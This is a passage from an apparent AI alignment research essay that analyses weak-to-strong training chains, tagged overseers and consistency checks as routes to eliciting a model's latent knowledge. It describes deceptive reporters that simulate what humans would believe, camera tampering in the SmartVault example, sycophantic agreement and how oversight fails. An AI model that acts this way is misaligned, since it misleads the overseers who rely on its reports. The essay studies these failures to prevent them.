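2. Fine-tune M₂ on M₁'s labels, then have M₂ produce labels of its own.
3. Repeat with M₃ and the rest, until Mₙ has trained on the labels of Mₙ₋₁.

Burns and colleagues used three rounds of training, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess puzzles, bootstrapping gave a higher PGR than direct training, especially for the largest students. As the student grew, accuracy levelled off under direct training but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary runs, the gains were small on the language datasets, and there were none on reward modelling.

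Their explanation is that PGR on chess was high when the gap between the models was small and low when it was large, so several small steps should work better than one large step. On the other two tasks, PGR rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap widened, so this reason for taking small steps doesn't apply.

This explains the chess results but probably does not fully explain those for reward modelling. Suppose the first supervisor is 40% accurate and the next three models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%. If every student closes the same share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, bootstrapping still produces a better final model than direct training, because each new student builds on the previous one's gains.

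| Share of the gap closed | One step to the largest model | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on small steps, 10% on the big one | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| 40% on any step | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| 10% on any step | 43.0% | 45.6% |

The last row is roughly the reward-modelling case, where a chain should have nearly doubled the PGR, from 10% to 19%. Noise in a preliminary experiment could hide a gain that small. Alternatively, a student trained on weak labels may make a worse teacher than an equally accurate model trained on correct labels. Its remaining mistakes are ones it learned from its supervisor, and the next student, a similar model with similar pretraining, can probably learn them too.

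### What passes down the chain

In Li and Cai's linear theory, a student keeps the part of its supervisor's answers that its features can express. They analyse one student at a time, so applying the theory twice is an extension. Let P₁ be the projection for the intermediate student and P₂ the projection for a larger student that can express everything the intermediate one can. The intermediate student turns the supervisor's answers g into P₁g. The larger student turns those into P₂P₁g, which equals P₁g. It filters nothing because it can already express everything in its labels.

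The chain may still beat direct training, but only because the intermediate student was a narrower filter. If f is the truth and e the supervisor's error, the chain's squared error is lower than that of direct training by

‖(P₂ − P₁)e‖² − ‖(P₂ − P₁)f‖²

The first term is the part of the error that the larger student would have copied and the intermediate one could not. The second is the part of the truth that the intermediate student failed to pass on for the same reason. If these terms are 0.07 and 0.02, the chain lowers the squared error by 0.05. If the values are swapped, the squared error rises by 0.05.

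By the same algebra, a second round with a student of the same size changes nothing, since applying P₁ twice is the same as applying it once. EleutherAI tried several changes, mostly without success, including "strong-to-strong training", in which a strong model supervises another strong one. That is consistent with the algebra, though a language model is not a linear learner. Li and Cai note that a learner that doesn't start from zero adds an offset that needs separate treatment. A pretrained model's own knowledge would enter through this offset, and in this picture only that knowledge could let a later student correct an earlier one.

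An error therefore passes down the sequence when each student can easily pick it up. *ErrOPD* (2026) measures this for a single round of *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. With one pair of models, every student that made the teacher's error in at least 0.11% of its samples before training reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that never made the error did not acquire it. The change was abrupt, occurring at a starting error rate between 0.05% and 0.11% for those models and between 0.09% and 0.33% for another student.

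Training can also introduce one error while correcting another. In one constructed case, the teacher tended to close lists too early, while the student never did this but often ran past the end. Training stopped the student from running past the end but also made it close lists too early. A teacher without this fault corrected the overrun just as well without passing on anything else.

If this held along a whole chain, one student with no inclination towards an error would stop it from being passed on. But the protection comes from letting the student generate the training text. Bootstrapping trains on labels, which can include wrong answers the student would never have produced, so we shouldn't expect ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning to have this protection.

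### Later chains

The most favourable recent result comes from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, who chained openly available Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on chess puzzles. They ran the chain both with all the labels and with only those that a *trust function* rated most reliable. The trust function is a small network that reads the teacher's internal state after it has answered and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The table gives each student's accuracy on held-out puzzles. The first teacher's accuracy was 6.9%.

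| How the student trained | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels straight from the 0.6B model | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels straight from the 0.6B model | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Without the filter, chaining gained 3.1 points at 4B, 0.5 at 8B and 1.0 at 14B, which is about what the explanation from Burns and colleagues predicts. If the last row is taken as the ceiling, one direct step already had a PGR of 69% at 4B, 89% at 8B and 94% at 14B, so PGR rose with student size and a chain had little left to recover. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, PGR fell with student size, which left a chain much more to recover.

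With the filter, the advantage of chaining grew along the chain, from 1.5 points to 4.1. The 14B student also beat the 46.1% reached by a student trained directly on filtered labels from the 8B model. It beat the model trained on correct labels by a wide margin because that model was trained on the same number of randomly chosen puzzles, while the filter picks from a larger pool and leans towards easier ones. Some of the moves that the filter kept and the dataset marked wrong were also better than the official solution, according to the chess engine Stockfish. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves with the official ones, accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the gain comes from choosing the examples.

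The drawback for ELK is that the filter was itself trained on correct labels, which an ELK trainer has only for easy cases. On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on correctly labelled puzzles from the same source as the puzzles it filtered, so each link in the chain had a check that did not depend on the previous link. On other subjects, the filter did carry over between datasets in the same format, such as from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but it did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

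*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of transfer. The study applied reinforcement learning only to a model of half a billion parameters, then passed its skill up through sizes as large as 14 billion by on-policy distillation. All eight chains peaked below direct distillation from the smallest model. The chains scored 60.4% at 3B, compared with 61.4% for direct distillation, 70.0–71.3% compared with 72.7% at 7B, and 76.8% compared with 77.7% at 14B. Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences are small but consistent, and the study presents them as a reversal of the chess gains.

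One explanation it mentions is that every stage is a bottleneck for the features that the original expert acquired. In the linear sketch, this is the case where the intermediate student loses more of the truth than of the error. The setup also differs from weak-to-strong elicitation because the small model has learned something by reinforcement learning that the larger ones haven't, and any stage can lose it. In a weak-to-strong chain, the larger models are supposed to have more knowledge than their teacher already, and the chain only has to elicit it.

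Two studies from 2024 each tested a single intermediate model. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, a weak model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step gave some protection against loss of accuracy, but GPT-4o mini still picked up too much of the weak model's corruption. *Super(ficial)-alignment* studied a problem closer to ELK, in which a strong model misbehaves in cases its weak supervisor doesn't know about. Putting an intermediate model between the supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved generalisation and consistently lowered the "deception score" for this misbehaviour, but did not eliminate it. The suggested reason for the improvement is that the intermediate model knows about some of the cases the weak one missed, which leaves open the cases that neither knows about.

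Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more places where something can go wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies this trade-off in theory, using a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain involves overseeing behaviour, with no training on labels, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose one big step succeeds 40% of the time, each of two half-sized steps 70%, and each of four quarter-sized steps 80%. The whole chain then succeeds 40% of the time with one step, 49% with two and 41% with four, so two steps are best. Engels estimated success rates in four games played by language models, at a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4% for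 a war game, and they fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

### Carrying the reporter from one predictor to the next

Several entrants to the 2022 ELK contest proposed training a sequence of reporters, and the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for the idea. The trainer builds gradually more powerful predictors M₁, …, M_N and a reporter for each, R₁, …, R_N. The trainer penalises the difference between each reporter and the one before it, whereas the ordinary preference for simple reporters would penalise the size of R_N itself. The proposal can be read as relying on the same intuition as bootstrapping, that many small steps are safer than one big one.

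In bootstrapping, each student receives only labels from the previous student. It starts from its own pretrained weights, and the loss does not require it to produce its answers in a way that resembles its predecessor's. The contest strategy instead carries the reporter itself forward, so there is some reason to expect a reporter that started honest to stay honest.

The invented Game of Life numbers from earlier illustrate why this could work. For objects in a box of side s, the direct translator took 5s² bits and the human simulator took 1,600 + 20s. At side 30 the translator needs 4,500 bits and the simulator 2,200, so a plain penalty favors the simulator. Now suppose the side grows by one at a time and each larger pattern extends the smaller one. Updating the translator from side 29 to side 30 takes only 295 bits, while replacing it with a simulator takes 2,200. The update stays smaller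 at every later step, since it takes about 10s bits and the replacement always takes more than 20s. In a single jump from side 20 to side 100, however, updating the translator would take 48,000 bits and switching to the simulator only 3,600.

The strategy needs the first reporter to be honest and successive predictors to be close together. The hope is that the first predictor is simple enough for direct translation to be the easiest way to answer questions. The Alignment Research Center connects the proposal with a common view among machine learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

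The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of representing the world. For example, a predictor can model the Game of Life cell by cell or by tracking the moving shapes called gliders, and there may be no intermediate representation. The predictor can still adopt the new representation smoothly, for instance by averaging the predictions of the two and giving the new one a weight of 1% at first. But an honest reporter needs a complete translator for gliders as soon as gliders matter at all. If that translator takes 50,000 bits and a simulator takes 3,600, the penalty favours a reporter that handles the new part by simulation.

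The resulting reporter translates honestly when the predictor's knowledge is stored in the old form and answers like a human observer when it is stored in the new one. The rest of the translator probably also becomes easier to lose, although the contest results do not state this explicitly. The argument for small steps assumed that adding a simulator requires a large change to the reporter, however few questions the simulator answers. A reporter that already contains one may need very little further change to use it for other questions.

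A builder can hope that the predictor uses intermediate representations. It might simulate some regions with cells and others with gliders, and so need a way to convert between them. The reporter could then reuse that method. The Alignment Research Center replies that in the worrying cases, translating is harder than predicting with either representation. A predictor with spare bits would then probably improve its predictions more by refining the new representation until it replaces the old one than by learning to translate between them.

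The counterexample predicts that honesty should hold over many steps and then break at one of them, even if that step increases size or accuracy no more than the others do, and only for questions whose answers depend on the new representation. Testing this requires a separate measurement of where the representation changes. An experimenter could choose a network whose method of solving a task is known to change abruptly during training, save copies at successive points, and carry a small reporter from each copy to the next, with a penalty on how much the reporter changes. She would supply labels only for the easy questions, then test the reporter on the hard ones both before and after the change.

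None of the chained experiments above is close to this. Their models pass on labels or, in the distillation studies, probabilities, and the experiments measure the students' accuracy without examining what changes inside them. The chess chains improved steadily, with no sudden collapse at any link. But Burns and colleagues used models with the same architecture and pretraining data, so there was no particular reason to expect a jump in representation. A jump would also not threaten bootstrapping in the same way, since each student has to find its own translation from scratch.

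### Extrapolating from better and better overseers

Another contest proposal uses the improvement in human supervision as the training signal. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth in a series of increasingly careful human judgements, which become correct for large enough n. H(1) might be a quick look at the video, H(2) an hour with the sensor logs, and H(3) a week with a team of engineers. The trainer fits a model to H(1) through H(N) and hopes that it generalises to the truth, or at least to H(K) for some very large K. The Alignment Research Center listed this proposal separately from the prizewinning strategies.

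Bootstrapping resembles it in using supervisors that improve along the way, and this is also an interpretation. But each bootstrapped student sees only the latest supervisor's labels, so it has no trend to extrapolate from.

The model may learn to simulate H(M) for some M beyond N instead of translating directly. H(M) would be a better overseer than any used in training, but it could still be fooled. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating directly, training does not favor the translator. The resulting model would look like a success because it would be more accurate than every overseer it learned from, but it would report that the diamond is safe whenever a thief is good enough to fool H(M).

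Many contestants suggested that AI assistants could help people label better. The Alignment Research Center answered that its human simulator already represents the limit of that process, in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next one. It concedes that a simulator of such an elaborate process could be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might give the right answer every time, but showing this would take a new argument.

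One fix is to tag each training example with the number of the overseer that produced it. A model that learned a single H(M) would then do badly, because it would not reproduce the mistakes of H(1) on the examples tagged 1. Training would favour a function that takes n and returns H(n), and at deployment the trainer would supply a very large n. But the easiest way to do well on every tag in the data is to model the process that produced the data, which leaves the answer undefined for tags that the process could never have produced. If the trainer asks for overseer 1,000 and the best explanation of that number is a typing error, the model may answer as if the trainer had typed 10.

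The two counterexamples predict different errors in a weak-to-strong experiment. A student that has learned H(M) should make the same mistakes as some supervisor better than any used in training. An experimenter could check this by fine-tuning such a supervisor and measuring how often the student agrees with it on the questions it gets wrong. A student for which the high tag is undefined should still follow the tags within the training range, but at the high tag it should behave erratically or as it does for a tag it knows.

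### Evaluation-conditioned training

The closest test of the tagged version is *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026). They attach to each training example a description of how good the feedback on it is. At deployment, they give the model the description of a better evaluator than any it met in training. They present the method as a response to ELK and hope it will draw out the model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator. The method closely resembles the contest's tagged overseers, though this comparison is an interpretation.

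The main difference is that their tags are in words. A model can learn what the index n means only from the data, whereas pretraining text includes a great deal about careful and careless judges, so a pretrained model may already be able to predict what a perfect judge would say.

In the cleaner of their two experiments, a model has to check sums. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which is wrong half the time, and the model replies that it is correct or incorrect. Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using an evaluator who can be swayed by agreement. A number s between 0.5 and 1.5 sets how suggestible the evaluator is, and apart from a bonus for varied outputs the reward is:

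| The user's answer is | Model replies "correct" | Model replies "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the prompt states the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage of the maximum, from 33% to 100%. At deployment the label is 0%, which represents a strict evaluator that was absent from training. One control group received no labels, and another received randomly shuffled labels.

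Because s averages 1 over the training range, a model that can't see the label earns as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. An honest checker and a model that always agrees therefore receive the same average reward, like the two reporters in ELK's SmartVault example, and the starting model was already close to always agreeing. If the model can see the label, the best policy is to be honest when the label is below 67% and to agree when it is above.

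The tagged model said "correct" to a wrong answer in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for the model without labels and 47.6% for the one with shuffled labels. These seem to be shares of all questions, so the control models accepted nearly every wrong answer. The tagged model's accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the model without labels and 48.4% for the one with shuffled labels. When Harris and colleagues varied the label at test time, the tagged model agreed with more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible evaluator, while the control models agreed at a high rate whatever the label.

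Harris and colleagues trained each version nine times from different random seeds, and the averages obscure differences between runs. Six of the tagged runs learned to follow the label, and three stayed as agreeable as the original model. If those three had roughly the baseline's accuracy, the other six averaged about 85%. The three failed runs seem never to have learned to use the tag, so they don't look like the contest's counterexample, which requires a model that follows the tags in training but fails on an unfamiliar one.

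The test is also easier than the case that worries the Alignment Research Center. In half the training range, with labels from 33% to 67%, the evaluator already rewards correcting the user. The model has learned that a low number means honesty, and it has to extend that rule to a lower number. In ELK, every overseer in training would be fooled on the important questions, and the high tag would have to elicit answers that were never rewarded in training. Harris and colleagues also used the held-out range to choose which saved version of the model to use, checking performance at a label of 17% every 50 steps. This resembles the early stopping on correct labels that Burns and colleagues called cheating, and a trainer without correct answers for the strict regime could not do it.

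In their other experiment, on political balance, Harris and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write replies to 6,480 prompts that argue for opposing sides of the same issues. Each reply followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and was weaker when the prompt went against the profile. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these replies with the matching profile as a label, then at deployment asked for a fifth profile, "unbiased", which was not in the training data. Another Claude model judged 64.8% of 1,350 new pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The share of refusals fell from 3.8% to 0.5%.

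But the original Llama model, given the same instruction to be unbiased and no additional training, scored 82.0%. So the labels limited the damage that slanted data did to an ability the model already had, and there is no sign that they drew out anything it had been withholding. The test also doesn't match what ELK needs, which is generalization to an overseer beyond all those in training, because "unbiased" lies between the four profiles. Harris and colleagues call the findings directional because the models that wrote the training replies and judged the results come from the same family. They describe both experiments as proofs of concept on short synthetic tasks.

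They discuss a problem close to the contest's counterexample, in which a model treats the label as a clue to which of the real evaluators it is dealing with and discounts a label that fits none of them. They argue that the model will still take the label at face value to some degree, because even a small increase in its confidence about one part of the evaluation would count. They also see no reason to think that a label is a worse source of information because it is a poor clue to which real evaluator is at work, and they expect the model to use a label in whichever way is most available in the context. They say they are uncertain about this. The argument shows that the label will have some influence, but not that it will have the right influence. A model might take "an evaluator who cannot be fooled" entirely seriously and still answer as the most careful human experts it has read about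 would, which would again be H(M).

*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a related method that tags the output, whereas Harris and colleagues tag the evaluator. It attaches one of five quality labels, or a written critique, to training text and requests high quality when the model is in use. The five-label version doesn't depend on extrapolation, because the model has already seen text of the requested quality.

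A sharper test would use several weak supervisors of increasing size to label the same kind of question for one large student, with each supervisor's strength written into the prompt. At test time, the prompt would name a strength above all of them. The main measure would be the student's accuracy on questions that *every* training supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model gets right, because no tag seen in training is attached to the true answer on those questions. Neither of the two experiments by Harris and colleagues has such a set of questions, and the chained studies don't tag their labels. Shuffled tags would serve as a control, as they did for Harris and colleagues. The test would also need a held-out supervisor stronger than the rest, to check whether the student's remaining errors match that supervisor's.

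## Generative fine-tuning and sharing the predictor's representations

Before the student sees any labels, generative fine-tuning trains it to predict the next word in text related to the task, as in pretraining. This is meant to make the concept behind the task more salient, so that even poor labels are enough to pick it out.

Burns and colleagues took the idea from earlier research in which a language model trained only to predict the text of unlabelled online reviews came to represent prominently whether a review was positive or negative. Keeping track of the reviewer's opinion helps a model predict the next word, so ordinary next-word training strengthened the model's representation of that opinion.

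### The reward-modelling results

They tried the method on reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Each item in the ChatGPT comparison data contains a conversation, two or more candidate replies and a person's preference between them. The procedure was:

1. Remove the preferences and train the student to predict the text of every conversation and every reply, including the replies people ranked worst.
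2. Fine-tune the student on the weak supervisor's preferences, as before.

The first step also improved the models trained on correct preferences, so Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling model the same extra training before comparing. For example, if a supervisor is 60% accurate, its student 61.5% and the ceiling 75%, the PGR is 10%. If the extra step raises the student to 64% and the ceiling to 77%, the PGR is 4/17, or about 24%. Using the old ceiling would give about 27%.

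The PGR rose by roughly 10–20% even with the higher ceiling. These seem to be percentage points, because adding early stopping on correct labels, which gives about 5 points on its own, brought the PGR to roughly 30–40%. That is competitive with the other two families of tasks, although a trainer could not stop on correct labels in practice. The PGR also improved when the supervisors had the extra training too, so the gain does not depend on the student having read text that its supervisor had not.

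The higher ceiling makes the result harder to interpret as elicitation. The model may have learned something new from the unlabelled conversations, or it may already have had knowledge that correct labels alone failed to elicit. The published comparison does not distinguish these explanations. Part of the gain may also come from matching normal practice, since developers usually start a reward model from one already trained on examples of good replies.

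Burns and colleagues caution that although removing the preferences should in principle remove any information about which reply people liked, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. A student that learns to predict such text learns what competent replies look like, which no weak supervisor could have taught it. They compare this to pretraining text, which already contains answers from competent people, and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models in future. Some of the gain might disappear when training a superhuman model, because nobody could supply replies from a more capable writer.

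### How far salience explains the results

Salience could explain why five-example prompts work with the largest models, and why plain fine-tuning does poorly on reward modelling but improves after generative fine-tuning on chat replies. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a concept was salient is that the student learned it. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions.

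They did try one independent measure, which is how well a linear probe can read the correct answer from the model's final activations. These are average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

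Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after plain fine-tuning. The student's activations contained more accurate information than its answers did, a small version of the situation ELK describes. Earlier research on misleading cues had similarly found that models fine-tuned on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. Burns and colleagues suggest using weak labels to make a concept easier to read and then eliciting it with a simple probing method.

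The 78% figure depends on correct labels for the probe, which an ELK trainer would have only for the easy questions. It also covers only one concept. Training on the supervisor's labels presumably also made the supervisor's answers easier to read from the model's representations, but the published comparison includes no probe for those answers. The truth can become more salient during training and still be less salient than the supervisor's opinion. The same problem affects unsupervised methods that look for a model's most prominent feature.

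### Learning from less data and sharing parameters

ELK has no strategy called generative fine-tuning, so matching it to one is an interpretation. If the student corresponds to the predictor, then generative fine-tuning trains the predictor further before a reporter is attached. The two closest ideas in Christiano and colleagues are training the reporter on less data and sharing parameters between the reporter and the predictor.

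Using less data helps because it widens the margin of error described earlier, though not by enough to cover a typical weak supervisor's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also warn that any method of speeding up learning must not favour the human simulator, and they give sharing parameters with the predictor as an example of what to avoid. They add that an honest reporter may need a lot of data anyway, since the hardest cases for ELK are those where the honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

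Some sharing of representations is unavoidable, because a direct translator has to report information from the predictor's own computation. The risk is that a human simulator can run the video through the part of the predictor that models people and output the result.

In the invented Game of Life example, a simulator that modelled people from scratch became simpler than the translator above 400 cells. If the predictor already contains the human model and the simulator needs only 100 bits to find and use it, that threshold falls to 20 cells, because the translator needs 5 bits per cell. A penalty on complexity then selects the wrong reporter even for objects in a 5 by 5 box.

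Christiano and colleagues nonetheless treat this problem as secondary. Christiano had made it his main example in an earlier essay, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, had framed the difficulty similarly. The ELK report changed the emphasis because preventing the reuse only moves the crossing point back to 400 cells, and above that a simulator that models people from scratch is still favored. Ruling out that simulator takes something other than a preference for simplicity, and the two simulators behave alike in most other respects.

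The penalty on reporters that fit many predictors favours a reporter whose parameters also describe the predictor, but this sharing helps the honest and dishonest reporters equally. A predictor that contains people takes more space to describe, and both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions. In the earlier example, the translator had a 500-bit advantage. If 1,000 of the predictor's bits describe people, either reporter could save them, so the difference is still 500 bits. Christiano and colleagues expect most attempts to use sharing to favour the honest reporter to have the same result.

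ELK's ordering of the arguments makes sense for someone who needs a method that works however large the predictor becomes. An experimenter has one model of a particular size, so it matters a great deal to her whether the failure begins at 20 cells or at 400. Generative fine-tuning on human writing may strengthen the part of the model that a simulator would reuse, so ELK's secondary argument bears most directly on this method.

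### What people would say and what is true

Next-word training rewards a model for predicting what a writer will write, so knowing the truth helps only to the extent that writers state it. The truth and the popular answer predict text equally well on subjects where people are nearly always right, but the popular answer predicts it better where a misconception is common. Fine-tuning on text full of human judgements should therefore make both "what is true" and "what people would say" more salient to the model, perhaps the second more than the first. This should help when the popular answer is true and hurt when it is false. This prediction is an inference from the weight-sharing argument, and none of the authors cited here makes it about generative fine-tuning.

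The effect also depends on who supplies the labels. In an earlier example, the truthful student started with a loss 100 units lower than the imitator's. Suppose extra text lowers the loss for reporting the truth by 50 units and the loss for giving the popular answer by 80. If a small model supplies the labels, the imitator has to reproduce that model's mistakes. Human writing contains very little about those, so the truthful student's advantage grows to 150. If people supply the labels, the imitator has to reproduce what people would say, and the advantage shrinks to 70. The extra text would therefore help in an experiment where a small model stands in for human supervisors, but do harm when people supervise the model themselves.

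The gain in reward modelling is good evidence that training on relevant text makes human judgement easier to elicit. It doesn't show whether the same training helps elicit the truth where people get it wrong, because the correct label in reward modelling is whatever a person preferred. In the SmartVault, the counterpart of a reward model is the model that predicts whether people will judge a video good. That prediction can be accurate even when the diamond is gone, which is the problem ELK was posed to solve.

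The image experiment comes a little closer, since its students had learned without labels, but it has no matching run that added human judgements.

A high PGR would not settle the question either. Suppose the supervisor answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, the strong ceiling model answers 900 correctly, and the popular answer is correct on 800. A student that always gives the popular answer recovers 60% of the gap. This looks like a success, even though the student is wrong on all 200 questions that people get wrong.

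An experiment that separates the two would need questions on one subject, such as medicine, in two groups. On the agreed questions the popular answer is correct, and on the split questions it is a common misconception. A survey would establish the popular answers and specialists the correct ones. The experimenter would then:

1. Make three copies of a large pretrained model. Train one on discussions of the subject by ordinary people and one on the same amount of text about something unrelated, and give the third no extra text. Remove passages that answer the test questions.
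2. Fine-tune all three on correct labels for agreed questions only, so that the truth and the popular answer fit the labels equally well.
3. Test each copy on new questions from both groups. On the split questions, count how often it gives the popular answer.

If the prediction is right, the copy trained on the discussions will do at least as well as the others on the agreed questions and give the popular answer more often on the split ones. If it improves on both kinds of question, the text has made the truth more salient than the popular answer, and the worry does not apply to that model and subject.

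The discussions might also change what the model knows, and if it has absorbed a misconception, it is not withholding anything. To check, the experimenter would fine-tune another model from each starting point on correct labels for some split questions and test it on others. If the model that read the discussions reaches the same ceiling as the rest, it kept its knowledge and the failure is in its reporting.

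Another version of the experiment could vary whose writing the model is trained on. Christiano and colleagues recommend training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor is uncertain about what the human evaluators can do. One copy of the model could be trained on discussions by the people whose opinions the survey recorded, and another only on text by other people. If the first copy gave more popular answers, that would suggest the model had learned about those particular judges.

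### A theory of eliciting features

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of how weak labels draw out something a student has partly learned in pretraining. They represent each pair of a prompt and a response as a vector x with d numbers. The true reward is a sum over tasks,

r*(x) = r₁*(θ₁·x) + r₂*(θ₂·x) + … + r_K*(θ_K·x)

where each θ is a direction of length 1, and the reward for a task depends only on how far x extends in that direction. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. A neuron also has a direction, and its *alignment* with a feature is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The main assumptions are:

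- For each task, pretraining has identified a set of s dimensions, fewer than d, that contains the feature. The student does not know which direction within that set is the right one.
- The weak model is a specialist in one task. Its neurons already point almost exactly along the target feature, and its answers are close to correct on average.
- The student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them lie within the s dimensions for the target task.
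- The trainer limits each weak label z to a small range and then replaces it with z·eᶻ.

The last assumption matters because some reward patterns give a badly aligned neuron almost no signal. With a fourth-degree pattern, the push on a neuron is proportional to the cube of its alignment. A random neuron in 128 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.09, and the cube of that is 128 times smaller. The transformed labels contain a second-degree pattern, which makes the push proportional to the alignment itself, so small alignments grow by a constant factor per step.

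The main theorem states that after a number of steps of order s^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of the student's target neurons point almost exactly along the target feature. Because this number depends on s and not on d, knowing the right region greatly reduces the data needed. A second result limits how far the student's neurons for other tasks move, provided those tasks have enough neurons or a small enough share of the reward. This matters for ELK because the predictor must keep its abilities while the reporter learns. By contrast, ordinary training on correct labels can pull neurons for related tasks onto the target feature, erasing what the student had learned about those tasks.

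Awano and Suzuki checked this on synthetic data with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks whose features had an alignment of 0.3. After 10,000 steps with weak labels, the target neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own feature. With correct labels, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the neurons for the other task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target.

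The comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the training on correct labels used inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions and did not transform the labels. Awano and Suzuki argue that such inputs would need more data even with the transformation when s is small enough, but they don't compare against correct labels on the student's own inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student aligns better with the target than the weak model does. The student "surpasses" its supervisor in that it learns the supervisor's speciality and keeps its own other abilities, which is compatible with a PGR of zero on the target task.

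They interpret generative fine-tuning as concentrating the student's own inputs on the target task, which in their theory improves the best alignment the student can reach. They add that the extra training might pull neurons for other tasks towards the target, making the student forget more. This interpretation is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the reward-modelling gain, because those students learned from a fixed set of comparisons rather than from inputs they generated. The theory also covers only the network's first layer and symmetric reward patterns, which give the same value for x and −x.

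### When the wrong feature is stronger

The theorem assumes that the weak model points at the right feature, so it does not directly cover a student in which a wrong feature is stronger than the right one. The argument below extends the theorem's reasoning to two features, "true" and "popular", but Awano and Suzuki do not prove this extension.

The mathematics is the same for true and false features, so if the weak model points to the popular feature, the student learns it just as efficiently. If the weak model points only to the true feature, a wrong feature that is merely prominent in the student should do limited harm, because the labels push the neurons towards the true feature and nothing reinforces the wrong one.

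A mixed supervisor is more realistic. Suppose the true and popular features are at right angles, and a neuron starts with an alignment of 0.2 with the true feature and 0.1 with the popular one. The labels follow the popular answer slightly more closely, so without rescaling, training on them would double the neuron's alignment with the popular feature every 800 steps and with the true feature every 1,000. As in the theory, the trainer rescales the neuron's direction to length 1 after each step.

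| Steps | Alignment with the true feature | Alignment with the popular feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8,000 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 12,000 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The student first improves and then gets worse, as many weakly supervised students do. The decline starts later if the truth has a larger head start, which generative fine-tuning could provide. But generative fine-tuning could equally give the head start to the popular feature, and then the student would never favor the truth over it.

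ELK's easy questions are different because the true and popular features take the same value on every training input. Let δ be the difference between the two feature directions, so that δ·x = 0 for every training input x. Each training step moves a neuron by a multiple of x, which doesn't change its component along δ, and then rescales it, which doesn't change that component's sign. A neuron that starts closer to the popular feature therefore stays closer to it, however many easy questions the trainer adds. The theorem's inputs vary in every direction within the s dimensions, so they include cases where the two features differ, which the weak model labels almost correctly. An ELK trainer has no such labels, so in this simplified network the pretraining text alone determines which feature the neuron ends up closer to.

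## Consistency training and penalties for inconsistent answers

If a popular belief matches the truth on every easy question, labels for those questions cannot distinguish the two. Consistency can be checked without labels, because a trainer can see whether a model's answers fit together without knowing which are right. In ELK, the same check is the basis for penalizing reporters whose answers to different questions conflict. In work on language models, it has led to training methods that need no supervisor.

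### How a human simulator's answers can clash

Christiano and colleagues suggest running the predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the reporter's answers. A human simulator's answers are meant to be convincing in each situation separately, so they may look reasonable individually but odd together. For example, two plans might involve almost the same actions and produce almost the same video, with tampering visible to a person in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it may be reporting what people notice.

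In one example, covering some range of situations, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. So the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some plans have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory as the first step in an attack on the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns a 49% chance of tampering when X is present. People can see X but don't know what it does, so their estimate stays at 1%.

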